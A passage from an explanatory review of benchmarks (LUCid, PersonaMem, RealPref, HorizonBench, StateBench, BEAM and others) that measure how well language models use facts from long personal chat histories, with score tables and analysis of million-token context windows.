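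The Qwen reranker that Okite and colleagues tested had to rank only 30 sessions, one or more of them relevant. On the hard subset it placed the relevant session in the top ten for 13.3% of queries, compared with 33% for a random order. The reranker evidently can connect a user's veganism with a question about fish, but not a memory of 1963 with a question about a workout. Ordinary language models asked to rank the sessions did not beat a random order either. Gemini 3 Flash reached 31.5% and GPT-5.4-mini 8.2%. Telling GPT-5.4-mini to look for facts about the user that would change the answer, even in sessions on other topics, raised its score to 12.3%. The same instruction raised Qwen3.5-27B from 12.9% to 34.9%, about what a random order would achieve.

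Writing notes about each session beforehand worked better than plain session search if the search could return many results. With 30 results from the 200-session version, such a system found the evidence for 50.6% of the hard queries, while plain session search found it for 1.2%. This may be because a summary is more likely than the raw chat to mention what the conversation reveals about the user.

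### Answers from the whole history

A model that receives the whole history does not have to search by similarity, at least not explicitly. Okite and colleagues gave four models the 50-session version and used a model to judge whether each answer suited the user. They included only the user's messages, which contain all the evidence. This cut the input to about 9,000 tokens. They also ran the queries with no history, with only the relevant session, and with the fact stated outright.

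| Model | No history | Full history | Evidence only | Fact stated outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.7% | 57.2% | 80.4% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 47.4% | 51.4% | 70.5% | 94.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.9% | 49.3% | 78.2% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.1% | 49.0% | 74.4% | 95.4% |

The paper's main claim is that even state-of-the-art models give answers that fit the user only about half the time. All four models tested are the smaller, cheaper kind (the abstract lists GPT-5.4, but the tables list GPT-5.4-mini), so a leading model could well do better. But the result overstates how well three of them used the history, since reading it raised their scores by only 2 to 4 points. Gemini 3 Flash gained 14.5 points, a little over a third of what it gained from the relevant session alone.

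Scores without a history can be high because a cautious generic answer suits many users. Averaged over the four models, 74% of answers to health queries were acceptable with no history, compared with 10% for queries that depend on the user's country, where the models mostly assumed a Western one. The country queries are therefore a cleaner test. Given the relevant session, the models answered 83% of them correctly.

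Some failures in the evidence-only column are not the model's fault. In one example, the user mentions that their right leg feels stiff after long days, and the judge expects the answer to allow for an old knee ligament strain from a cycling accident. Nobody could infer that injury from a stiff leg. The gap of 16 to 24 points between the last two columns therefore includes both cases where the model misread the evidence and cases where the evidence did not contain the fact.

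To see the effect of length, they ran Qwen3.5-27B, with its reasoning mode off, on histories of different sizes.

| Input | Average tokens | Answers that suited the user |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant session only | 502 | 74.4% |
| 5 sessions | 1,021 | 60.3% |
| 10 sessions | 1,972 | 54.2% |
| 30 sessions | 5,744 | 50.8% |
| 50 sessions | 9,325 | 49.0% |
| 200 sessions | 36,530 | 47.5% |
| No history | n/a | 46.1% |

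Three-quarters of the loss came within the first 2,000 tokens. None of these runs reached 100,000 tokens, but by 36,500 tokens the model scored only 1.4 points higher than it did with no information about the user.

The steep early drop could come from the evidence being unlike the query or from the filler being on the query's topic, and LUCid's design combines the two. The filler reveals nothing about the user, so it contains no competing facts about them, but on-topic text can still draw a model's attention. *UNREAL* (2026) reports that on NoLiMa, filler chosen by search for its similarity to the question lowers scores more than random filler does, and that the gap widens as more filler is added. Running LUCid's queries with random filler would show how much of the drop comes from the evidence being unlike the query.

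### How common such questions are

LUCid selects for difficulty twice, so one could object that it shows how to defeat similarity search but little about real users. A 65-year-old hints at their age in many conversations, and some of these will be about bad knees or the gym. LUCid takes a group of such sessions and keeps the one least similar to the question, whereas a real history would also contain the sessions that are easier to find.

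The objection is right about the numbers. A recall of 0.0067 does not estimate how often search fails in practice, and Okite and colleagues themselves call LUCid a diagnostic test, not a full measure of personalisation in real use. Outside the hard subset, under the same selection rules, the same session search found a relevant session in its first five results for about half of the queries. The share of real messages that need any earlier information can also be small. It was 3.4% in the companion chats Behnam and colleagues sampled, and questions like LUCid's can only be part of that share.

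People ordinarily ask for a workout, a bank account or a taco recipe without mentioning their age, country or religion. In PrefEval and LongMemEval, the evidence nearly always resembles the question, so a high score on either is little evidence that an assistant would take a user's age into account when suggesting a workout if the age came up only in passing.

Rare failures can also be serious. LUCid includes 43 queries in which a teenager asks for help with something such as getting alcohol. When told that the user was a teenager, the four models answered suitably between 91% and 100% of the time. When they had to infer this from the one session that reveals it, the best of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, answered suitably 51% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini did so 26% of the time.

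## Whether the facts are scattered or out of date

A model can find a relevant passage and still answer wrongly, because the passage may be out of date or hold only part of the answer. Suppose that around token 90,000 of the invented history, the user asked the assistant to simplify a letter from an allergy clinic, in which a doctor explains that a supervised test has ruled out the peanut allergy. The user can now eat trail mix on the train. But the email draft at token 20,000 is still in the history, and a model that finds only the draft will steer the user away from peanuts. In this case the user only misses a snack. If the history instead mentioned months of peanut butter sandwiches before a new allergy diagnosis, a model that found only the earlier passages could suggest food that puts the user in hospital.

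A single lookup also fails when the user reveals the allergy in pieces. They might ask for a satay recipe without the sauce, then whether an itchy mouth after a biscuit is anything to worry about, and later for a nut-free cake for their own birthday. No single session establishes an allergy, but together they make one likely. The user may also never report the test result. If they only mention that they no longer carry adrenaline pens, the model has to work out whether the allergy it read about 70,000 tokens earlier is still current.

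### Seven kinds of question in the first PersonaMem

Jiang and colleagues built the first PersonaMem, from April 2025, around changes in users' preferences. GPT-4o wrote a dated timeline for each of 20 invented people, recording their preferences and when and why these changed. One user, for example, loves Italian food until they discover a gluten allergy. Each history joins 10, 20 or 60 sessions, which come to about 32,000, 128,000 or 1 million tokens respectively. The model picks one of four replies, and the wrong ones are based on outdated or irrelevant facts about the user.

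The questions come in seven types. The table gives scores at 128,000 tokens for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which tied with two other models for first place at 52% overall, and the average for all 15 models. Newer models have since replaced all 15.

| Question type | What the right reply does | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a change | Recalls why a preference changed | 77% | 72% |
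| Full course of a preference | Recounts how it changed over time | 65% | 62% |
| Shared facts | Draws on something the user mentioned | 54% | 46% |
| Latest preference | Recognises the current preference | 59% | 43% |
| Recommendations | Suggests something that fits the current preference | 55% | 43% |
| New scenarios | Applies a preference to a different topic | 54% | 36% |
| New ideas | Suggests something the user has not mentioned | 15% | 18% |

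On average, the models were worse at recognising the current preference than at recounting all the changes that led to it, even though the second task seems to include the first. Jiang and colleagues suggest that asking about all the changes prompts the model to go through every update. The multiple-choice format may also help, because an answer option that describes two stages in order gives the model more to check against the history. The train ride question is one of the recommendation questions, which don't prompt the model to go through the updates.

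Some questions ask for a new idea, such as a restaurant the user has never tried. A model has to rule out every restaurant they have tried, so no single passage contains the evidence. On these questions, 12 of the 15 models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because they favoured options that resembled things in the history, which are wrong answers here.

Jiang and colleagues also sorted the scores by how many sessions had passed since the user last mentioned the preference. The average was 74% at one session and 46% at two. It stayed between 35% and 48% from two to 16 sessions, jumped to 60% at 17, and fell to 37% at 20. The researchers interpret this pattern as the familiar weakness of models with information in the middle of long inputs. But all 15 models improved between 16 and 17 sessions, which suggests that the questions at 17 happened to be easier. The large drop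 from one session to two is clear, and distance had much less effect after that.

### Why the latest mention can mislead

A model could handle the clinic letter correctly by believing the later passage whenever two disagree. This simple rule should do well on the knowledge-update questions in LongMemEval.

The latest mention of a fact may describe the past, however. Some weeks after the letter, the user might write, "Back when I thought I was allergic to peanuts, I never went near a Thai restaurant." That is now the latest mention of the allergy, and a model that matches on topic and date would wrongly conclude that the user is allergic.

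*When Context Changes* (2026) tested this case with a user who switches from visual learning to reading and later remarks that visual was an earlier choice and no longer current. Only the position of that remark varied between tests. Qwen2.5-7B gave the old preference 36.7% of the time when the remark was closer to the question and 14.8% when it was further away. A small model can evidently be misled by the most recent mention of a preference even when the user has said it is outdated. GPT-4o, already a strong model in 2024, never gave the old preference in either position.

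Few tests check whether a system always prefers the latest mention of a fact. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* includes questions in which a later mention has no authority and the earlier value is correct. A system that always prefers the latest mention cannot score well on both these questions and those where the latest value is correct.

### Evidence spread over several sessions

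Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, introduced RealPref, which varies how plainly users express a preference. It has 100 invented users with ten preferences each, and every preference exists in four forms:

1. The user states it directly.
2. The user mentions it outright in the course of a related conversation.
3. The user implies it through a rhetorical question, a metaphor or an expression of emotion.
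4. The user reveals it gradually over several sessions, by reporting experiences and giving feedback.

Only the fourth form resembles the example of the satay, the itchy mouth and the birthday cake. An early session may even show the user willing to try something they later avoid.

Each model wrote free-form replies, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored them from 1 to 5 on whether they showed awareness of the preference, whether they complied with it, and how useful they were. With histories of 37,000 tokens, scores were lower when preferences were implied than when they were stated directly. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini had the largest drops. Scores fell less for the other five models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and Guo and colleagues think this is because those models hardly used the preferences, however they were expressed.

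Length mattered too. Using only preferences of the fourth form, the researchers lengthened the histories from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens with conversations that reveal nothing about the user, and scores fell again. They then kept the length at 142,000 but moved 105,000 tokens of the filler to the end, after everything the user had revealed. Scores dropped further, so the distance between the evidence and the question has an effect of its own. This doesn't quite fit PersonaMem, where distance mattered little after the first couple of sessions, but most of the PersonaMem history is the user's own conversation and RealPref's is nearly all filler. (A RealPref user's own sessions come to only 2,000 or 3,000 tokens.)

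Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *PERMA* that mixing dialogue about a user's preferences with irrelevant dialogue reduces personalisation to needle-in-a-haystack retrieval. The model has to find the few sessions that concern the user, and the test leaves out how one event leads to another and how preferences build up.

Their alternative starts from a timeline of events for each of ten users, based on the profiles of real people. A preference first emerges in some events, and the user refines it in others. The users are always trying to get something done, such as booking a flight or finding a concert, and they show their preferences by rejecting suggestions or adding conditions. The researchers also made a version in which users leave out details, change the subject, contradict themselves, switch languages or use slang.

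The same request then appears at up to three points in the timeline: before the user has revealed anything relevant, right after the last relevant session, and at the end, after sessions on other subjects. In the allergy example, a tester would ask for a snack before the email draft, right after the clinic letter, and again some months later. The first answer shows what the model would suggest to anybody. Because the facts and the question stay the same, the difference between the second and third answers shows how much the model's use of those facts has declined over the later sessions. Some requests require the model to combine facts from several areas, such as food preferences and travel habits.

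Liu and colleagues found that memory systems linking related conversations extracted preferences more precisely, and with fewer tokens, than similarity search over the raw text. These systems still had trouble with longer timelines and with requests that involved several subjects.

Their criticism fits PrefEval well, because the user states one preference and strangers' conversations fill the rest of the history. It fits the first PersonaMem less well, because Jiang and colleagues added only a limited number of short, unrelated exchanges. It also applies partly to PERMA. The basic histories in PERMA average about 33,000 tokens, and Liu and colleagues made longer ones by interleaving irrelevant real chats by other people. Only five of the ten long histories exceed 100,000 tokens.

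### Changes that the user never states

In PersonaMem, the user eventually announces the new preference. In *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), the user doesn't announce the change when it happens. In the paper's example, a user likes to discuss philosophy through Socratic questions and answers. After becoming a chief executive, she prefers direct frameworks but doesn't say so. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, a model that answers with more questions has correctly remembered her old preference but missed the change.

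The data generator keeps a record of each user's preferences and of which depend on which, so that a change in diet can affect restaurant choices. It works in these steps:

1. It invents life events, and each one has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences.
2. If an event does so, a language model gives two to five connected preferences clearly different values.
3. The user mentions the event in a short conversation without giving the new values.
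4. Later conversations follow the new preferences, and some of them express these.
5. After at least 30 days in which a preference has not come up, a question tests it.

The 15% comes from a 13-week study of 160 people by Li and colleagues. Participants rated six preferences before a planned event and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, two to five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

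HorizonBench has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation averaging 163,000 tokens. About three-quarters of the conversations are emotional support, storytelling or romance, so the histories resemble a companion app's more than a work assistant's. Each question has five possible replies. If the user's preference has changed, one of the four wrong replies usually fits the old preference.

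The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Those low scores are partly due to how Li and colleagues selected the questions. They kept only the 9.4% of candidates that five models all got wrong without the history. This filter, like the one in PersonaMem-v2, lowers the score expected from guessing. When they also included questions that only three of the five models got wrong, the average score rose by 11.9 points.

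All 25 models chose the outdated preference slightly more often than chance would predict when they got questions about changed preferences wrong. It accounted for 29.2% of these errors on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly across the wrong options. Most wrong answers therefore reflected a preference the user never had. Opus 4.5 got about 48 of every 100 of these questions wrong, and roughly 15 of those answers matched the old preference, about three more than an even spread would give. Models scored only 2.7 points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. PersonaMem-v2 also showed a fairly small gap, with a wide spread.

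Li and colleagues conclude that remembering what a user said and knowing what they want now are separate capabilities. Their strongest support comes from a version with about 95,000 tokens, in which the user had expressed the tested preference within the last two weeks. Scores on unchanged preferences rose slightly, as they should if the passage was easier to find. But 47.7% of errors matched the outdated preference, compared with 38.2% in a set of long histories, so a recent statement is also easier to mistake for a current one.

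The models' reliance on old preferences is partly defensible, because the researchers' own study found that more than four in five life events left preferences roughly unchanged. An assistant that kept offering Socratic dialogue after a user's promotion would usually be right, and a cautious one might ask. When a preference has changed, the later conversations should correct the assistant. The new preference appeared more often than the old one in about two-thirds of the histories, but the models didn't do consistently better in those histories.

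Similarity search works poorly on unstated changes in preference, as it does on LUCid's hard subset. Ten messages picked by matching words included the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, compared with an expected 22.1% for ten picked at random. Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% on changed preferences when given the whole history and 42.2% when given those ten messages.

*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) found a larger gap on STALE, a test of whether a system notices that a fact about the user no longer holds. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 55.7% with the full text and 15.0% with passages from similarity search. It reached 75.4% with StateGraph, the paper's own system, which revises stored facts that depend on the changed one. If a user moves to another city, for example, the system should also question what it has stored about the user's gym and commute. The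 model evidently does not make all those corrections itself when it reads the full text.

### The same questions with only the evidence

Guo and colleagues tested whether scores in RealPref might fall because models can't piece a preference together from several sessions. They gave people and a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, only the sessions that reveal the preference. On multiple-choice questions about preferences spread over several sessions, people scored 96.0% and the model 95.9%. The format inflates these scores, since the model got 56.3% with no conversation at all, often because the right option was the odd one out. But the model also scored 95.2% on a true-or-false version, where it got only 54.6% without the conversation. A small model can therefore combine scattered hints when it is given only the relevant sessions and the question suggests what to look for.

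HorizonBench gave the opposite result with much stronger models. For 200 questions on changed preferences, Li and colleagues kept only the conversations that expressed the old preference, the one about the life event, and any that expressed the new preference. This cut the history to a median of 5,300 tokens.

| Model | Full history | Only the relevant conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 27.0% |
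| Gemini 4 Argon | 63.5% | 58.0% |

Removing about 97% of the text did not help either model, but adding one sentence in which the user states the change raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11. So the main difficulty on these questions is working out the new preference, not the length of the text or the need to search it. An equally explicit statement might help just as much with a preference that never changed. The gain would then reflect how vaguely users express themselves in this test, rather than a special difficulty with change.

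Some of the remaining errors come from the test itself, so even a perfect reader would probably score well below 100%. Three annotators read the old value and the user's side of the conversation about the event, then picked the new value from five options. Their majority choice matched the official answer on 86.7% of 60 questions. When GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were given a single reply on its own, they named the preference it was meant to express about 82% of the time.

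### The latest update and the whole chain

For some facts, the user states every change, but no single passage records the overall result. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces *StateBench*, which has four levels of difficulty. The team dinner examples are invented.

| Level | In code | In a chat about the dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | x = 4, never changed | "The dinner is for Sam's birthday." |
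| Overwritten value | x = 4, later x = 2 | "We've moved it to Friday." |
| Change relative to the old value | x = x + 5 | "Two more people are coming." |
| Exchange between values | swap x and y | "Ana and I have swapped jobs." |

For an overwritten value, the model needs only the last update. Everything before "We've moved it to Friday" is irrelevant to the date. For a running total, every update counts. If the headcount starts at *s*₀ and the changes are *d*₁ to *dₙ*, the current number is

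*sₙ* = *s*₀ + *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *dₙ*

and missing any one of them gives the wrong table size. With swaps, the order matters as well.

Even a low error rate can therefore make the final total unreliable after a long chain of updates. Suppose a model handles each update correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors never cancel out. After 1,000 updates, it has the right total with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each update instead replaced the previous value, the model would still be right 99.9% of the time, provided it found the last update.

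The researchers generated sequences with 8 to 64,000 updates and derived all four levels from the same source, so the number of variables and the positions of the updates match across levels. They asked Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna for the final values. All four models did well on fixed and overwritten values, but on the other two levels they fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens of input.

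These sequences contain no filler and no hints to interpret. *StateBench*, the announcement by the research institute Ai2 (Wiggers, 2026), gives the example of a murder mystery in which a reader must notice that John gave Mary the knife just before the killing. That example involves only one update, while the hard levels require the model to carry a result forward from one update to the next.

The researchers also trained small models from scratch on the task, with up to 256 updates per sequence. Models with a recurrent design, which revise a stored state as they read, then handled 64,000 updates perfectly on all but the hardest level. Models built only on attention got worse on sequences much longer than those they were trained on. Attention is well suited to looking up a passage, but this task requires computing a running total.

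Few personal facts change a thousand times, so the collapse at these lengths is little evidence of how models handle an ordinary headcount. It matters more for a user who logs spending, medicine doses or stock levels in a chat for months and then asks for the current total. A retrieval system that returns the five most similar messages can't answer that question, however good its search is, unless one of them gives the total.

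The clinic letter belongs to the easier group because it replaces one plain statement with another. The strongest models of late 2026 can be expected to follow the letter when both passages are in the window. If the user had only mentioned no longer carrying adrenaline pens, the HorizonBench results suggest that even a strong model given just the two passages might well keep treating the user as allergic.

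## Whether million-token windows hold up

Most tests of personal memory stop at about 128,000 tokens, but several developers advertise windows of a million. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5* lists a window of that size, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the same size for the version released in November 2026. A million tokens is about 750,000 words. At the rates estimated from real chats, someone who sends 25 messages a week would fill that window in roughly seven to sixteen months.

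A "million-token window" can mean three things. The weakest claim is that the model accepts a request of that size. A stronger claim is that it can find a fact anywhere in the text, so that a line about peanuts at token 20,000 still affects an answer at token 900,000. The strongest is that it can reason over the whole text, for example by adding up a year of expenses or working out which of a dozen remarks about an allergy still holds.

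Users can check a model's advertised window size by sending a long request, but they learn little from this about how well the model remembers what the request contains. In the 2024 RULER tests, two models with million-token windows had effective lengths of 16,000 tokens or less.

### Conversations about the user's own projects

*Beyond a Million Tokens* introduced BEAM, which tests the two stronger claims on personal histories. BEAM has 100 generated conversations, each between one simulated user and an assistant, with nominal lengths of 128,000 (labeled 100K in the results), 500,000, 1 million and 10 million tokens. The published scores are consistent with 20, 35, 35 and 10 conversations at these lengths, respectively. Each conversation has 20 questions, for 2,000 in total.

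The BEAM paper criticizes tests that build a long history by joining short sessions from different users. The topic changes abruptly at every join, so a model can easily tell the pieces apart and has less need to reason across the whole text. Each BEAM conversation instead follows one person through one story.

In BEAM, code and mathematics are part of the user's own continuing projects, whereas in PersonaMem-v2 they are padding that a model can safely ignore. About a third of BEAM's conversation titles concern coding or mathematics, such as building a budget tracker in Python or studying differential equations. In the coding conversations, the user pastes in broken code, asks for working code to run faster, or describes a feature they want. In the mathematics conversations, the user shares their working and asks for a correction or the next step. A question can depend on any of these exchanges.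 The other titles cover subjects such as therapy, buying a first home, and cooking for special diets and allergies.

The researchers built each conversation in five steps:

1. People chose the subject areas, GPT-4.1 proposed titles and themes, and people removed those that were too similar.
2. A language model wrote a plan, a series of dated stages with several points each. It worked from an invented profile (age, job, personality and so on), a network of family and friends, and a timeline.
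3. GPT-4.1 added three points to every stage, so that the conversation would contain contradictions, updated facts and standing instructions to ask about.
4. Llama 3.3 70B turned the points into user messages, a small batch at a time, because it repeated itself when it worked from a whole stage at once.
5. One model wrote the assistant's replies while another played the user, answering the assistant's questions and asking follow-up questions, with at most two rounds of each.

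A single plan cannot fill 10 million tokens, so the longest conversations use ten linked plans. Some of these conversations follow successive stages of a life, such as a trip and then a job search, while others divide one long story into ten parts. Conversations of a million tokens average 1,067 user messages, and those of 10 million average 10,435.

Two annotators rated the conversations for coherence, realism and depth, and the averages were between 4.5 and 4.7 out of 5. The full text was too long to read in practice, so they read 25 turns each at the start, middle and end, plus some random turns in between. The ratings show that short stretches of the conversations read well, but they are weak evidence that what the user says near the end fits with what they said 8 million tokens earlier.

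### Ten abilities, scored point by point

Every conversation has two questions for each of ten abilities. The examples below are all about a simulated user who is starting to invest in property.

| Ability | The question | What the right answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Information extraction | How much initial capital did I set aside? | $50,000 |
| Information update | How much initial capital have I allocated? | $60,000, the later figure |
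| Contradiction resolution | Have I ever attended a property webinar or meetup? | The user has said both yes and no, so the assistant should ask which is correct |
| Abstention | What advice did Manuel give about management companies? | The conversation doesn't include it |
| Multi-hop reasoning | How many banks did I consider for a mortgage? | Two, mentioned at different points |
| Temporal reasoning | How many days lay between two viewings? | Two |
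| Event ordering | In what order did my focus change? | Ten topics in the right sequence |
| Instruction following | How should I allocate next quarter's funds? | An itemised breakdown, because the user asked for one whenever they budget |
| Preference following | How should I compare several properties? | Measurable steps, because the user likes to decide from data |
| Summarisation | Can you summarise my whole project? | Budget, property choices, financing and plans |

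A fifth of the test's questions are about instructions and preferences. In these, as in the train ride question, the user makes an ordinary request, and the answer should depend on a fact from far back in the history.

For most BEAM questions, annotators split the ideal answer into small criteria, called nuggets. A model judge gives each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and the answer's score is the average. Suppose the ideal answer to a question about next quarter's funds has three criteria: an itemised list, a breakdown by category and a detailed cost analysis. A reply with a full list, a partial breakdown and no analysis earns (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.5. A model could therefore score 50% on BEAM by getting half the questions fully right or by giving half-right answers to all of them.

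Event ordering uses Kendall's tau-b, a measure of how well two orderings agree. When all the events are present and none are tied, it reduces to

τ = (*C* − *D*)/(*C* + *D*)

where *C* is the number of pairs of events in the right order and *D* the number in the wrong order. With four events there are six pairs. A model that swaps the middle two gets five pairs right and one wrong, so it scores 4/6, or 0.67.

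### The 2025 results

The original BEAM results are out of date, since much stronger models have replaced all four that the researchers tested. Those models received the conversation followed by the question. The table shows two whose context windows hold a million tokens.

| Ability | Llama-4-Maverick, 100K | Llama-4-Maverick, 1M | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 100K | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
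| Abstention | 20.0% | 22.1% | 80.0% | 64.2% |
| Information extraction | 51.0% | 48.9% | 33.3% | 37.4% |
| Information update | 30.0% | 16.4% | 12.5% | 10.7% |
| Contradiction resolution | 2.5% | 4.6% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Multi-hop reasoning | 15.2% | 17.4% | 20.0% | 8.3% |
| Temporal reasoning | 10.0% | 9.7% | 18.7% | 10.4% |
| Event ordering | 19.0% | 21.4% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Instruction following | 41.2% | 44.0% | 27.5% | 12.0% |
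| Preference following | 45.0% | 53.5% | 30.0% | 27.3% |
| Summarisation | 6.5% | 20.7% | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| **Average** | **24.0%** | **25.9%** | **24.2%** | **19.9%** |

The researchers conclude that even models with million-token windows struggle as conversations lengthen, but Llama-4-Maverick's average rose slightly, from 0.240 to 0.259. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average fell from 0.242 to 0.199. Both changes are small enough to be chance, with about 400 questions at the shorter length and 700 at the longer one.

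The columns also differ in more than length, because each length has its own conversations, with different users, topics and questions. Both models were much better at summarising conversations of a million tokens than conversations of 128,000, which suggests that some of the questions about the longer ones were easier. A cleaner test would ask the same questions about the same conversation and vary only the amount of other text.

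The table shows more clearly that these models scored badly at every length. Gemini found single facts about as well in a million tokens as in 128,000, but it got worse at following old instructions and at combining facts from different places. For that model, at least, the claim about finding facts held up better than the claim about reasoning over them. Llama was also still good at finding facts, but its score on updated facts, such as a clinic having since ruled out the peanut allergy, fell by almost half.

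The models of 2025 almost never resolved contradictions. None scored above 6% at any length, with or without a memory system, so a long history cannot be the main reason. The task requires the model to find two statements, see that they can't both be true, and ask the user about them. For example, if a user has written both that they have never reacted to a nut and that peanuts once put them in hospital, an assistant should ask about this before it suggests trail mix. A model that finds only one of the statements has no reason to ask. The model also has to distinguish a contradiction from an update, where the right answer is the later value.

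### Newer models in September 2026

*Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), a report by Alibaba's MAI Team, ran BEAM on much stronger models. The team put the history directly into each model's context, with a budget of a million or 256,000 tokens, and cut the earliest part of any history that exceeded it. The team also ran LongMemEval.

| Model | Token budget | LongMemEval | BEAM 100K | BEAM 500K | BEAM 1M | BEAM 10M |
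|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1M | 97.1% | 82.2% | 73.6% | 54.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1M | 94.2% | 74.2% | 63.6% | 51.1% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1M | 94.8% | 70.3% | 65.1% | 45.5% | 18.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1M | 94.4% | 68.0% | 59.2% | 41.4% | 17.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 256K | 95.4% | 77.1% | 44.6% | 40.9% | 21.8% |
| Qwen 27B | 256K | 94.4% | 76.3% | 43.7% | 40.8% | 23.1% |
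| Qwen 27B with a memory system | 256K | 95.8% | 78.0% | 71.4% | 74.0% | 65.5% |

With the whole LongMemEval history in context, leading models now answer well over 90% of the questions correctly, and Claude Opus 5 misses only about 3 in 100. GPT-4o scored 60.6% in 2024. At about 115,000 tokens, the claim that a model can find a plainly stated fact anywhere in its input is now largely true.

BEAM gives much less reason for confidence at a million tokens. Claude Opus 5 scored 73.63% on conversations of 500,000 tokens and 54.84% on conversations of a million. All six models with a million-token budget, four of which are in the table, scored 23 to 29 points lower at a million tokens than at the shortest length. These drops are too large and too uniform to be chance.

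The longer conversations still have different questions, which could be harder. The memory system gives a rough check because it passes selected evidence to the model, so the length of the history matters less. Four Qwen models using the system averaged 68.3% at 500,000 tokens and 70.3% at a million, so the questions about the longer conversations were not harder for a system that searches. The length of the input is therefore the most likely cause of the drop in the models that read the history directly.

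The scores average all ten abilities, so they don't show whether Claude Opus 5 failed to find facts or found them but could not combine them. The table also omits some of the strongest models of late 2026. The same report gives phone-task results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 but no memory results, and Claude Fable 5.2 came out afterwards. Any of these could score well above 54.84%.

### Lost inside the window or cut off before it

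A model can miss a user's peanut allergy because it overlooks the passage that mentions it, or because the software cut that passage from the input. Better attention could fix only the first problem.

Cutting the text to fit a budget of 256,000 tokens lowered the scores of Kimi K3 and Qwen 27B. Both did well on the shortest conversations but lost about 32 points at 500,000 tokens, where they received only the last half of the text. BEAM divides every conversation into ten equal parts and records which parts hold the evidence. At 500,000 tokens, the last half holds only about 38% of it, because the questions draw heavily on the early parts of the story.

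At 10 million tokens, every model receives only part of the conversation. A model with a budget of a million tokens receives the last tenth, which holds 2.41% of the evidence. The models with the smaller budget receive even less and scored about the same.

The scores are around 20% rather than close to zero partly because of abstention. One question in ten asks for something that was never in the conversation, and a model that has lost the history can still truthfully answer that it found nothing. Partial credit explains some of the rest. In the 2025 results, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 12.2% at 10 million tokens, and four-fifths of that came from abstention and event ordering. A model that scores 20% on BEAM may therefore remember almost nothing of the conversation.

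The baseline score that a model can get without most of the evidence also seems to depend on the conversation's length. At a million tokens, models that saw only the last quarter of the conversation, with about a sixth of the evidence, still scored 38–41%. Claude Opus 4.8, which had the million-token budget, scored 41.4%. It read up to four times as much text as Qwen 27B but had no visible advantage, although Qwen also did better on the shortest conversations. Claude Opus 5's 54.8% therefore looks less impressive than it would if the baseline were zero.

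The results at a million tokens for models with a million-token budget are the hardest to interpret, because the conversation is about as long as the budget. Tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) differ between models, so the same conversation may fit one model and overflow another. A small overflow would do little harm, since the first tenth of these conversations holds only 0.2% of the evidence, but the second tenth holds 21.6%. If a model's tokenizer split the conversation into 1.25 million tokens, the cut would remove the first fifth of the conversation and about 22% of the evidence.

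At 500,000 tokens, Qwen 27B lost about 62% of the evidence and scored 33 points lower than on the shortest conversations. As a rough estimate, at the same rate, losing 22% would lower the score by about 11 points. Claude Opus 5's score fell 19 points between 500,000 and a million tokens, so losing 22% of the evidence would probably explain only part of the drop. Testers could remove the doubt by using conversations of 800,000 tokens, which would fit easily in every million-token window.

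The same caution applies to the gains from the memory system. The system reads the whole history in advance and stores a summary of each piece with a link to the original text. When a newer fact replaces an older one, the system marks the older one as out of date. To answer a question about a long history, it searches by meaning and keywords, lists the evidence, and checks that list against the original wording. The table shows the average over four Qwen models with and without the system.

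| Length | History in context | With the memory system |
|---|---|---|
| BEAM 100K | 71.1% | 72.1% |
| BEAM 500K | 42.2% | 68.3% |
| BEAM 1M | 40.4% | 70.3% |
| BEAM 10M | 23.4% | 61.7% |

The large gains all come at lengths where the plain Qwen models received only part of the history. When the whole history fitted, the average gain was about one point, and one of the four models dropped from 69.3% to 64.9%. So most of the improvement comes from searching text that the model would otherwise never have received, and the results are much weaker evidence of how searching affects performance when the history fits.

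At a million tokens, Qwen 27B with the memory system scored 74.0%, 19 points above Claude Opus 5, which had the history in context and did better on the shortest conversations. A weaker model with well-chosen evidence therefore beat a stronger one with nearly all of the text. The memory system is Alibaba's own, and it uses extra processing to read and organise the history before any question arrives.

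### What developers publish instead

Few developers report scores on personal histories, but Meta does. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), its report on a model small enough for a home computer, gives a BEAM score of 65.1% at 128,000 tokens, against 63.0% for Qwen3.6-27B and 58.2% for Gemma4-31B. The test is roughly as long as the model's advertised context length, which is 128,000 tokens or more. Alibaba's team measured 76.3% at BEAM's shortest length for a Qwen model the same size as Qwen3.6-27B. The model versions, settings or grading must have differed, so it is unsafe to rank models by BEAM scores from different reports.

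Developers more often support their claims about long inputs with GraphWalks and MRCR, two tests that have nothing to do with a user's life.

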